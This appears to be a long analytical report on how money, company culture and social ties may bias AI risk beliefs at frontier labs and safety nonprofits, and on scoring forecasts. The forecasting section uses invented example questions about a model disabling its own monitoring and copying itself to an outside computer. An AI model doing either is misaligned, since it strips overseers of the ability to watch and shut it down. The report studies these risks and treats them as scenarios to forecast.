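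People who work on AI face pressure both to understate and to overstate risk. Some policy professionals avoid mentioning extinction because they fear looking extreme, while members of the AI safety community can gain standing by reporting a high p(doom). An organization could find out which pressure is stronger among its staff by collecting anonymous risk estimates and comparing the overall results with what staff say in public.

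### Whom the public trusts about AI

AI experts start with less trust than other scientists. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) asked national samples of more than 1,500 Americans to rate scientists from 1 to 5, with 5 being the most favourable. The ratings below are from February 2025, except those for climate scientists, which are from November 2023.

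| | AI scientists | Scientists in general | Climate scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Unbiased in their field | 2.79 | 3.24 | 3.31 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |

Survey respondents rated AI scientists fairly close to the other groups on competence but much further behind on trustworthiness. More credentials would do little to close the trust gap, and practices that demonstrate honesty and independence are more likely to help. The survey treated AI scientists as one group, so it can't show whether people trust a safety researcher at a nonprofit more than an engineer at a frontier lab. Separately, Gallup (2026) found that Americans had become less likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly.

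These opinions have little to do with party politics so far. The gap between liberals and conservatives in their overall view of AI science was 0.28 points in 2025, compared with 1.32 for climate science.

### Did sensational warnings cause a backlash?

In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that careless campaigning had already damaged the cause of AI safety (Amodei, 2026). When worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, he wrote, some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent, using language that recalled religion or science fiction and demanding extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thought it was clear even then that a backlash would follow and that the issue would become culturally polarized and gridlocked. By 2025 and 2026, he wrote, AI's opportunities rather than its risks were driving many political decisions,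 even though the real danger had come considerably closer.

Polls offer little support for the claim about polarization, at least among voters. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 2,519 American adults in October 2025, found that 49% of Democrats, 50% of independents and 47% of Republicans considered AI very or extremely risky for society. The share of Americans who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The drop is consistent with a backlash, but also with people getting used to chatbots.

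Politicians may have turned away from AI risk even though voters didn't. But Amodei gives no evidence that alarming rhetoric was the reason. Other possible causes include the investors and executives who fund campaigns against AI regulation. Campaigners can reply that these opponents had money at stake and would have resisted a politely worded proposal too. They can also point out that Amodei runs a company that a pause would stop, so he has an interest in making calls for one look unreasonable, though that doesn't make him wrong about tone. To test his claim, researchers would need to show measured and sensational versions of the same warning to similar audiences and track their support for regulation over time.

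Surveys from a public event at Harvard in March 2026 hint at how different listeners respond to a stark message. The event centred on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and included a two-sided conversation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that among the 89 people who answered surveys before and after, the median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. Among self-described experts, nobody raised their estimates and 20% lowered them. People put off by the title presumably stayed away, so the results can't rule out a backlash. They do show how speakers could get misleading feedback, since the newcomers they win over may be the listeners least able to spot a weak argument.

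Critics also accuse people who warn about AI of crying wolf, because earlier models didn't cause a catastrophe. Whether the charge is fair depends on what they predicted. A group that gave each of five new models a 10% chance of causing a serious accident would expect to see no accidents 59% of the time. A group that gave each model a 60% chance would expect that only 1% of the time, and should lose most of its credibility after five releases without one. If both groups had said only that each model "could be disastrous", nobody could tell which had been wrong.

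## Money, equity and belief inside AI companies

Some of the most alarming statements about AI come from people who own shares in the companies building it. In September 2026, two months before Anthropic sold shares to the public, Hubinger said that staff there earnestly believe AI could kill all humans. That is more alarming than we would expect if money simply led people to make low risk estimates. Money may have a stronger effect on the belief that one's own company is the safest and so should stay ahead of the others.

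### The safest-lab argument

This belief rests on several premises:

- Someone will soon build AI far more capable than people, whatever this lab does.
- This lab is more careful than whoever would otherwise lead.
- Leading lets the lab turn its care into a safer outcome.
- Its presence doesn't speed up the race enough to cancel that benefit.
- It will accept large losses when safety requires them.

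If each premise has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. A lab might still do some good if one of them were false, for instance by publishing safety research without being in the lead, but it would have a much weaker reason to stay ahead.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defended working at a frontier AI lab when he joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its model, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he argued that such a lab can study dangerous behaviour in the newest models, share its findings, set an example for the industry and support regulation with unusual credibility. In a critique, *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), CA23 grants that commercial success brings influence over policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.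 CA23 also considers Anthropic's current models clearly better behaved than OpenAI's.

Carlsmith thought the industry would look worse without Anthropic, but added that this comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. If its safety researchers had gone to nonprofits, governments and other labs, they would have done some of the same good there, and Anthropic deserves credit only for the difference.

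The premise that a lead can be turned into safety is weaker. CA23 infers that Anthropic plans to race to the most capable AI it can control and then pause, using its lead for alignment research. But CA23 expects the lead to be less than a month. A lab with that lead would have helped speed up the race for years in return for a few weeks of research.

Carlsmith was also wary of any justification that relies on Anthropic doing something commercially very costly. Anthropic has since let outside evaluators work inside the company, delayed its next large training run and moved a substantial number of researchers from making models more powerful to making them safer. These sacrifices are better evidence than a promise, though a delay that let a rival overtake Anthropic would be a harder test.

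Even if every premise is true, the argument only compares labs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, points out that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still fall short of what the situation requires. If a careful lab cuts a 20% risk to 18%, the world is better off but still faces an 18% risk. Carlsmith agrees that no company, Anthropic included, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI much more capable than any human), and thinks a wiser world wouldn't let any of them try.

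### Why the labs can't all be right

Suppose the staff of three labs are each 90% sure that their own lab is the safest. At most one group can be right, and if one is, the average Brier score across the three is 0.54, where lower is better. If each group had said one in three, the average would be 0.22. Whichever lab is safest, the three groups as a whole are overconfident. One group, perhaps Anthropic's staff, may still be well informed, but how sincerely they hold their belief doesn't help determine whether they are.

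A weaker version of the belief could be true at every lab. If closing any of the three would send its customers to a fourth, more reckless company, then all three make the world safer by existing, but that wouldn't give any of them a reason to lead the other two. People can easily go from believing "we are better than our likely replacement" to believing "we must stay ahead of everyone", and only the second belief justifies going faster.

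The belief also makes the race harder to stop. Two labs can both sincerely want a slower pace, but if each will slow down only when comfortably ahead of the other, at least one will always be hurrying and shortening the other's lead.

### What staff say, and which staff say it

*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes how the argument that Anthropic is the lab most likely to do good affects judgment. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, later led a team that built research infrastructure, and left about three months before publishing the letter. According to the letter, Anthropic was at first unsure whether it should do research on making models more powerful. Then it planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually it saw progress toward AI that improves itself as desirable. The argument made each of these changes easy to justify.

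That justification depends on distrusting competitors, so staff who came to think better of OpenAI would have to think worse of their own work. Zarkesh had been proud of that work, found this deeply unsettling, and didn't fully recognize the motivated reasoning until after leaving.

One of the letter's examples leaves plenty of room for such reasoning. In November 2026 OpenAI published closely guarded figures on how well its base models predict text. Zarkesh called this an olive branch, because labs could use such figures to agree on a pace of development. The letter also raises the possibility that OpenAI prefers a measure that suits its own competitive position. An Anthropic employee who distrusts OpenAI could give only the second explanation without saying anything false.

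Zarkesh's present view may be motivated too. Someone who gave up a job at a very successful company has a reason to conclude that leaving was right. Zarkesh's doubts grew stronger over hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media. This could mean that Anthropic's staff had been missing something, or that people outside the company have a consensus of their own.

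Money isn't necessary for this kind of bias. Yoshua Bengio, whose academic research helped make modern AI possible, described his own case in an October 2026 open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He recalled playing down colleagues' warnings for years, "believing what I needed to believe" in order to continue work he loved, until ChatGPT's release made the conflict too great to ignore. Refusing shares in an AI company would not have protected him. His advice to leave also suits his current position, since he runs LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safer AI and wants to recruit the people he is urging to quit. He acknowledges that there are real reasons to stay, above all the information and resources that lab employees have.

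Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. He said that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). In an interview that Bengio quotes, he said that those who stayed had accepted that the race was happening and tried to make their own work as safe as possible, even if they thought there was a decent chance of losing control.

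An employee can hold this fatalistic view without underestimating the danger. She can give catastrophe a 30% chance and carry on if she believes that leaving would change nothing. Joe Benton (2026) describes the same predicament in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*. He wrote that many former colleagues were "terrified" by the systems they were building but felt trapped, because they might take part in enormous harm if they continued but would be replaced by less conscientious people if they stopped.

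People who resign in protest are a selected group, so their number is little evidence of what the remaining staff think. 虎嗅网's *末日布道、地下派对和隐身的老板娘* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, puts voluntary turnover at Anthropic at 1%, or about 50 people a year at its current size of 5,000. If all of them left over doubts about the company, 5% of staff could have such doubts, with one in five of those leaving each year, or 20% could have them, with one in twenty leaving. Employees forfeit unvested shares when they leave, which makes it harder to tell how many doubters stay. Some resignations are also hard to interpret. When Mrinank Sharma stepped down as head of Anthropic's safeguards research, Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation, Listened* complained that his letter was too vague to show what worried him.

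The statements of people who stayed are therefore especially useful. Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% while still employed at Anthropic, and added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, posted in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior employees usually hold the most shares, so if shares lowered people's risk estimates, one would expect senior employees to be less concerned. But many of Anthropic's earliest employees came from the AI safety community and were worried before they had any shares, so the pattern Marks describes doesn't rule out such an effect. Benton similarly points out that Hubinger had worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before language models made money.

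The two men's candour shows that Anthropic's staff can publicly give a high estimate of AI risk and keep their jobs. It is weaker evidence that they can question the belief that Anthropic should lead. Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. An employee who doubts the argument about competitors is questioning the company's strategy, which may be harder to do at work than saying AI is dangerous.

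Sceptics about AI risk see a different bias in these statements. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, responded to the September posts by denying that Anthropic or OpenAI can create superintelligent AI. If that is right, colleagues who tell each other that humanity's fate depends on them are exaggerating their own importance, and their high estimates are another product of the job. His claim is about what the technology can do, so researchers can test it against new models, which they can't do with an extinction estimate. Interviews with frightened staff can't show whether he is right.

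### Essays, memos and a culture interview

The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with Anthropic's culture, and Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes its report at length. Amodei leads the company through essays, long internal memos and twice-monthly talks that staff jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". The Post found that staff treat several of his beliefs as obvious, including that AI will inevitably surpass humans and that the United States must limit China's AI development. Both beliefs support the safest-lab argument, because if powerful AI is inevitable and the rivals are dangerous, the only remaining choice is who builds it.

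Anthropic screened applicants with a "culture interview", even for back-office jobs. In a text message to a candidate, one hiring manager jokingly described it as a bit of an "are you ready for the cult" interview. The joke doesn't show what interviewers asked, but if they were looking for agreement with the mission, the employees who read Amodei's essays were already inclined to agree with them.

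An internal memo from 2022, which became public through a court case, suggests that Amodei's alarm is sincere. In it he put the chance that AI would destroy humanity or permanently stunt it at 20 to 30%, close to the 10 to 25% he has given in public, although the two figures cover somewhat different outcomes. If he were exaggerating the danger to attract attention, he would have had little reason to give his own staff such a high figure. He also seems to have kept a similar estimate even as his wealth increased enormously.

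*Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) shows how someone can lose confidence in a doubt without anyone suppressing it. Ivan Vendrov describes his junior job at Anthropic between October 2022 and May 2023, when about forty people shared the office. He doubted that the company's approach to alignment would work on more powerful systems. The leadership responded readily to criticism, and his colleagues were brilliant. "I can't win any of the arguments", he recalls thinking, so he decided he needed better arguments and swallowed his doubts. But a newcomer debating forty able people who have already considered the question will usually lose, even when he is right. Vendrov warns that he wrote from memory and that emotional moments were the easiest to recall.

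Even then, not everyone was there for the same reason. When someone at lunch said they had all joined because they worried about extinction, a teammate replied that some just thought the technology was cool. After an awkward pause, the conversation moved on. The company now employs more than 5,000 people, and *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Rapid hiring could improve calibration by adding people who don't share the founders' assumptions. It could also replace staff who would give up money for safety with staff who came for the money, and headcount doesn't show which is happening.

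The company's critics say it has failed by its own standards. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares, posting as So8res (2026), wasn't certain whether it can be moral to build dangerous technology because one would do it more safely than others. But he argued that anyone who does so must also do everything in their power to "*change the circumstances*". He complained that when an interviewer asked Amodei in September whether AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject and said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Amodei may have meant Anthropic's own systems, or he may have been softening his message before the share sale. One interview is weak evidence for either, but people are entitled to ask how his answer fits with the memo.

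Anthropic generally replies to such criticism by saying that it has sought to create "a race to the top on safety". A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants to show that careful development can succeed commercially and to get AI companies to compete on safety. This answers part of Soares's challenge, since rivals that copy good practices do change the circumstances, but it can't excuse every increase in speed. To support its reply, Anthropic would have to show that competitors copied its precautions more than they sped up in response to its products. Zarkesh credits the company with important precedents on safety and transparency but still concludes that it has significantly accelerated the race.

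### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Coxon's comparison suggests that the bias takes different forms at different companies. He said OpenAI's staff took the danger less seriously. If so, the safest-lab argument would matter less to them, because people who don't expect a catastrophe don't need an excuse for building AI. The OpenAI employee quoted earlier on hiring gave a similar impression of colleagues there. Both are individual accounts, and Coxon was leaving one of the two companies when he compared them.

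Employees of other AI companies are concerned too. By the time Nolan wrote in September, more than 1,300 employees of several frontier labs, including senior researchers at OpenAI, had signed the July statement on tools for slowing AI. A reader of Carlsmith's post noted that several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also signed the Statement on Superintelligence, a 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and has public support. Carlsmith was not among the signatories, although his post supports the statement's aim. Signing shows that an employee is willing to publicly favour restraint for everyone, which is easier than asking their own employer to slow down first.

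Outsiders can also be biased. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Anthropic's staff might dismiss this as the view of someone who worked for a competitor, just as OpenAI's staff might dismiss the views of Anthropic's staff. It would be better to ask employees of every lab to rank the other labs on safety. If staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind independently put Anthropic first among their rivals, its employees would have much better grounds for their confidence.

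### What a delay costs the person who recommends it

Carlsmith named several ways his job at Anthropic might distort what he says or believes. He agreed with the company that he would need approval only for writing about his work there and could otherwise write freely in his own name. He still expected some informal pressure, and said that if he couldn't write what he wanted, he would consider that a strong reason to leave. He also worried that the company might be an echo chamber. He had published his main views before joining, so readers can at least compare his later views with those. He planned to keep talking to people who disagreed, but he wouldn't promise never to move toward his colleagues' opinions, since they might be right.

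A reader asked him why he felt comfortable accepting shares when his work might one day lead him to conclude that a model was too dangerous to release. To see how large this conflict can be, suppose a three-month delay would lower the share price by 10%.

| Employee | Shares | Loss if the delay happens | Chance that the recommendation is decisive | Expected cost of recommending it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
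| Junior tester | $1 million | $100,000 | 1% | $1,000 |
| Head of testing | $20 million | $2 million | 20% | $400,000 |
| Founder | $5 billion | $500 million | 50% | $250 million |

The people whose advice matters most have the strongest financial reason not to give it, but they also have a personal interest in surviving. If the junior tester would pay $100,000 to avoid a one-point risk of dying, she gains if the delay reduces the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point. At the same rate, the head of testing would need a reduction of 20 points, although the true figure would be lower because people generally pay more for safety as they get richer. Carlsmith thinks that even a selfish person would probably gain from delaying superintelligence by a few years. If so, the shares would mainly make an employee hesitate over delays with small or uncertain benefits, rather than reverse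 her interests. Most individual decisions about a release involve delays of this kind.

虎嗅网's article repeats an investment site's estimate that Anthropic's share sale left about 600 employees with more than $100 million each. Each founder sold shares worth about $280 million. According to Nolan, the company's value then fell from $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day to nearly $1 trillion within nine days. On paper, its employees therefore lost about four times as much as they would from the delay in the example. A founder with $280 million in hand may no longer care much about another million, but people in that position also use money to measure success and pay for ambitions, so the pressure may fade more slowly than their need for money.

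Promising to give the money away doesn't remove the conflict, because the more an employee cares about the charities, the more reason she has to want the company to succeed. An Anthropic employee who joined the discussion said that relatively early staff could have donations of up to half their shares matched three to one. An employee with $10 million in shares could therefore keep $5 million and direct $20 million to charity. If the share price then fell by 10%, she would lose $500,000 and her charities would lose $2 million, assuming the match is also in shares. If she had kept all her shares, the total loss would be only $1 million.

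The employee, who had pledged half of their shares, doubted that holding them made much difference, because colleagues' much larger holdings would fund similar causes and giving up one person's shares would leave 99% of the charitable motive in place. The employee had never noticed thinking about the share price when arguing for something costly to the company, and guessed that where people live and who they spend time with distort their views far more. A reader replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, and the employee agreed that outsiders had no reason to trust this self-assessment. Another participant thought the social bias was a reason to do more, by both refusing the shares and planning how to resist friends' influence. An employer can remove a financial stake by changing a contract, which is easier than changing an employee's friends.

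Carlsmith accepted that the conflict was real but decided to take the shares for now. He wanted to be able to donate, and he also valued security, freedom and being able to help his family. The alternatives he discussed included paying everyone in cash, paying only safety staff in cash, and expecting safety staff to accept much lower pay. He worried that the last option would drive away strong researchers who care somewhat about safety but also about money, and who could earn more by making models more powerful.

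Paying safety staff in cash instead of shares would remove the incentive that grows with the share price, and it would let outsiders trust them more. Suppose a safety researcher receives $300,000 in cash instead of $300,000 in shares, and the share price then rises fivefold. A colleague who took shares now has $1.5 million. If the company topped up the researcher's cash to match, she would have the same interest in the share price as before. The company could instead pay a somewhat larger fixed sum at the start, to compensate for the lost chance of a windfall. She would still know which answer her employer preferred, and Moore and colleagues' experiments suggest that this alone can bias judgment.

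Inside the company, a shareholder's warning might be more persuasive. One participant imagined an employee telling colleagues that a delay would hurt everyone's shares, including their own, but was still the right decision. A company could get both benefits by paying the people who test its models in cash and encouraging colleagues with shares to argue for caution.

Comparing staff across labs could help show how strongly shares affect beliefs. Google DeepMind's staff receive shares in its parent company, Alphabet, which also earns money from search and advertising. If frontier models made up a fifth of Alphabet's value, a delay that cut their value by 10% would lower its share price by only 2%. OpenAI's employees, like Anthropic's, hold most of their equity in a company that depends on its models, and OpenAI is preparing its own share sale at a valuation of more than $1 trillion. If shares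 strongly affect beliefs, Google DeepMind's staff should be less convinced than the others that their company has to stay ahead. If staff at all three are equally convinced, the more likely causes are friends, pride in the work and selective hiring.

### How the money reaches safety nonprofits

Anthropic and the nonprofits that assess AI risk have shared people and money from the beginning. Anthropic's early investors included Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, and Jaan Tallinn, another large donor to AI safety. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Carlsmith moved from Coefficient Giving to Anthropic, while Benton left Anthropic for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI companies' systems. These moves spread scarce expertise, but they also mean that people often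 assess the work of their friends, former colleagues and possible future employers.

Employees' donations could make the financial tie much stronger. If 60 people each gave away half of a $100 million stake, they would donate $3 billion before any matching. That is about fifteen times what Coefficient Giving spent on its programme for transformative AI between January 2024 and late 2025. How much will arrive, and when, is uncertain. Some of it will go to other causes, and 虎嗅网's *Anthropic伪人公司* (2026) notes that a pledge to donate 80% of equity is revocable.

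A nonprofit can become dependent on donations before it receives them. One that expects 40% of next year's budget to come from people who hold Anthropic shares would lose 16% of that budget if the shares lost 40% of their value and donations fell in proportion. Its director therefore has a reason to hope the company does well and to be polite about it, even if no donor asks for anything. Donors can also shape the field just by funding the groups whose work already impresses them, as in the simulations of drug research.

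Donors from Anthropic tend to think that AI is very dangerous and that Anthropic is handling it better than other companies, so nonprofits that agree with them on both points may find it easiest to raise money. The resulting bias could make a nonprofit too generous to Anthropic without lowering its overall estimate of AI risk. Its independence is therefore easier to judge from how it responds to similar mistakes by Anthropic and its competitors than from that estimate.

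Some safety groups do criticize Anthropic openly, so the field as a whole hasn't fallen silent. On the day before the share sale, the Center for AI Safety signed a public statement accusing Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI that the company warns about (Center for AI Safety, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026). We can't tell from this why other groups didn't sign. They may have disagreed with the statement, thought signing was outside their job or worried about donors.

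Nonprofits can accept money from AI lab shareholders and still reduce their financial dependence on the labs and donors. They can sell donated shares as soon as they receive them, so that their budgets don't depend on the share price, and ask for multi-year commitments that donors can't withdraw after a critical report. They can also publish the percentage of their income that comes from people with a stake in each lab. A reader who knew that a group got half its money from Anthropic shareholders could discount its praise of Anthropic and give extra weight to its criticism.

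## Keeping score of forecasts

When a nonprofit discloses its donors, readers learn that its judgment may be biased, but not how biased. The nonprofit can measure the bias more directly by recording forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes, scoring them afterwards, and comparing its scores with those of outsiders who answered the same questions.

### Four questions for a campaign group

Many predictions are too vague to score. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to learn from past forecasts made at least ten years ahead, but found that they were often too imprecise to judge. A campaign group's claim that "AI will soon escape control" has the same fault.

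Suppose the group makes the claim precise: by the end of 2030, an AI system will run for a month on computers its developer doesn't control, and the developer won't be able to shut it down. The staff give this a 20% chance. They would have to wait four years for the answer, so they also write four questions about 2027. A panel of outsiders answers them without seeing the staff's figures. The outcomes below are invented.

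| By the end of 2027 | Staff | Outsiders | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI completes software tasks that take an expert two weeks, with 80% success | 70% | 50% | Yes |
| A lab reports that a model disabled its own monitoring during ordinary work | 80% | 60% | Yes |
| A lab confirms that a model copied itself to an outside computer without permission | 40% | 10% | No |
| AI causes an event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 20% | 5% | No |

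The staff's Brier score is 0.08 and the outsiders' is 0.11, so the staff did slightly better. But the staff gave every alarming event a higher probability than the outsiders did, which helps their score only when such events happen. If the first question had gone the other way, the staff would have scored 0.18 and done worse than the outsiders. Even if the outsiders' probabilities were exactly right, the outsiders would need about 50 unrelated questions like these to have a 98% chance of scoring better than the staff.

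The scores measure the staff's judgment. To learn about the claim itself, the staff must also say beforehand what each answer would imply about it. Suppose they think a model is 80% likely to copy itself by the end of 2027 if AI is going to escape by 2030, and 30% likely if it isn't. Combined with their 20% estimate of an escape, those figures match their 40% forecast. A "yes" would have raised that estimate to 40%, and the "no" should lower it to 7%. If they would rather stay at 20%, they must think the answer is weak evidence about an escape, and they should have said so before they knew it.

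Even a carefully worded question can produce an awkward result. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that the order didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. An organization that writes its own questions should let someone else rule on cases like this.

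Outside forecasts have become easier to get. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, but specialized AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions. In a contest that Wilson (2026) describes in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots, but the margin could easily have been chance. Alexander cautions that nobody yet knows how well this success carries over to unusual questions, and many questions about losing control of AI are unusual.

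### Tournaments and company markets

Systematic scoring of experts began after the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Tetlock collected experts' forecasts for about two decades and found that the average expert did little better than simple rules, such as predicting that nothing would change. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many.

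Tetlock later helped run the Good Judgment Project, which entered volunteers in a forecasting tournament sponsored by US intelligence. The project randomly assigned people to receive a short training in probability or not, and to work alone or in teams. People who were trained or worked in teams forecast more accurately, and because assignment was random, this is good evidence that training and teamwork helped. The project also tracked everyone's scores and put the best forecasters together in elite teams. These teams were more accurate too, but it is harder to tell how much grouping them helped, because their members were already the best.

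Companies have tried internal prediction markets, in which employees trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 70 cents, the price implies about a 70% chance of the event. An employee who thinks the chance is 50% can profit by selling, so a junior engineer can bet against the official view without arguing with a manager. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) studied such markets at Google and other firms. The markets generally improved on the companies' own expert forecasts, but prices at Google overstated the chance of outcomes good for Google. The bias shrank over time, and more experienced traders tended to bet against it.

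A frontier lab could run a market on whether its next model will pass an outside safety test. If prices were too high, the lab would learn that its staff were overconfident even with money at stake. The lab would have to exclude the people who build or run the test, since they could influence the result.

### Open Philanthropy checks its own predictions

Open Philanthropy staff who recommend a grant can include predictions in the recommendation document, such as a 70% chance that the grantee will have staff in two more European countries by a certain date. Prieto (2022) reviewed 2,850 of these predictions in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*. By March 2022, 1,345 had come due, and staff had scored 743 as true or false.

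The average Brier score was 0.217, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. About half the events happened and Prieto puts discrimination at 0.037, so miscalibration added only about 0.004 to the score. The staff's forecasts were well calibrated, but they did little to separate events that happened from those that didn't. Most of the staff had spent only seconds or minutes on each forecast. Untrained volunteers in the first year of the Good Judgment Project scored 0.21, though on different questions.

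Only slightly more than half of the eight events the staff considered more than 90% likely happened. Eight is a small sample, but if eight unrelated events each had a 95% chance of happening, three or more would fail to happen less than 1% of the time, so bad luck is not a very good explanation. Grant investigators write these predictions while arguing for the grant, which may tempt them to sound more certain than they are.

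The person who made a prediction usually scored it too, and could have scored it too generously without noticing. Staff also hadn't yet scored 487 predictions that were due, mostly because they were waiting to see whether the grant would come up for renewal. If those predictions averaged a score of 0.27, the overall score would rise to 0.24, barely better than assigning 50% to every prediction.

GiveWell, a nonprofit that recommends charities, found that its grant forecasts were slightly too optimistic. Some of them were about analyses that its researchers planned to do but hadn't finished when the forecasts came due. An organization that notices this kind of problem can fix it quickly, whatever it does about its forecasting score.

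### The 2022 tournament and the expert panel

From June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament on threats to humanity. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, and earned rewards for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, on four measures of AI, superforecasters had given the progress that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% among experts. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Experts expected machines to capture 60 times as much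 carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they actually captured.

The tournament results don't show that superforecasters' lower estimates of extinction from AI were also too low. The two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions, and, as noted earlier, accuracy had no relation to views on long-run risk. Individual forecasters didn't beat a rule that assumed no change, partly because many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, and an organization can do the same with very little effort.

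The Institute has surveyed a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month since 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are seven mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026.

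Panel members have since raised their expectations slightly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a ten-point scale of how important a technology is, on which electricity rates an 8. Experts' average expectation for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 between summer 2025 and spring 2026, and superforecasters raised theirs about twice as much. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if that happened, expected it in 2050. This implies a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), though people may quote it as even odds.

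Experts in the same survey predicted the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours, and the median prediction was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model that reached 3.1 hours.

The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. The median expert also estimated the chance that by 2050 an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, at 1% if AI progresses slowly to 2030 and 5% if it progresses rapidly. Resolved forecasts about AI progress can therefore affect a risk estimate. Ignoring the scenarios in between, someone who accepts these figures and raises the chance of rapid progress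 from 20% to 60% should raise their estimate of the risk from 1.8% to 3.4%.

Surveys like these can also contain mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its launch report, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers found an error in how it had framed a question that involved predicting other people's judgments.

### How forecasts of AI progress have missed

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AGI and sits on the panel, tallied how the forecasts of the previous 18 months had turned out. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and experts somewhat less. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 had given a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

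In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that both their own scenario of rapid AI progress and a survey of forecasters had overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of how well AI models fix problems in real software.

| Forecast | Predicted | Actual | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 | Todd |
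| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 | Todd |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 | Todd |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 (*AI 2027*) | 85% | 74.5% | Lifland and Kokotajlo |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 (survey) | 88% | 81% | Lifland and Kokotajlo |

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the survey's median forecasts were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, but close on most other benchmarks. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the forecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

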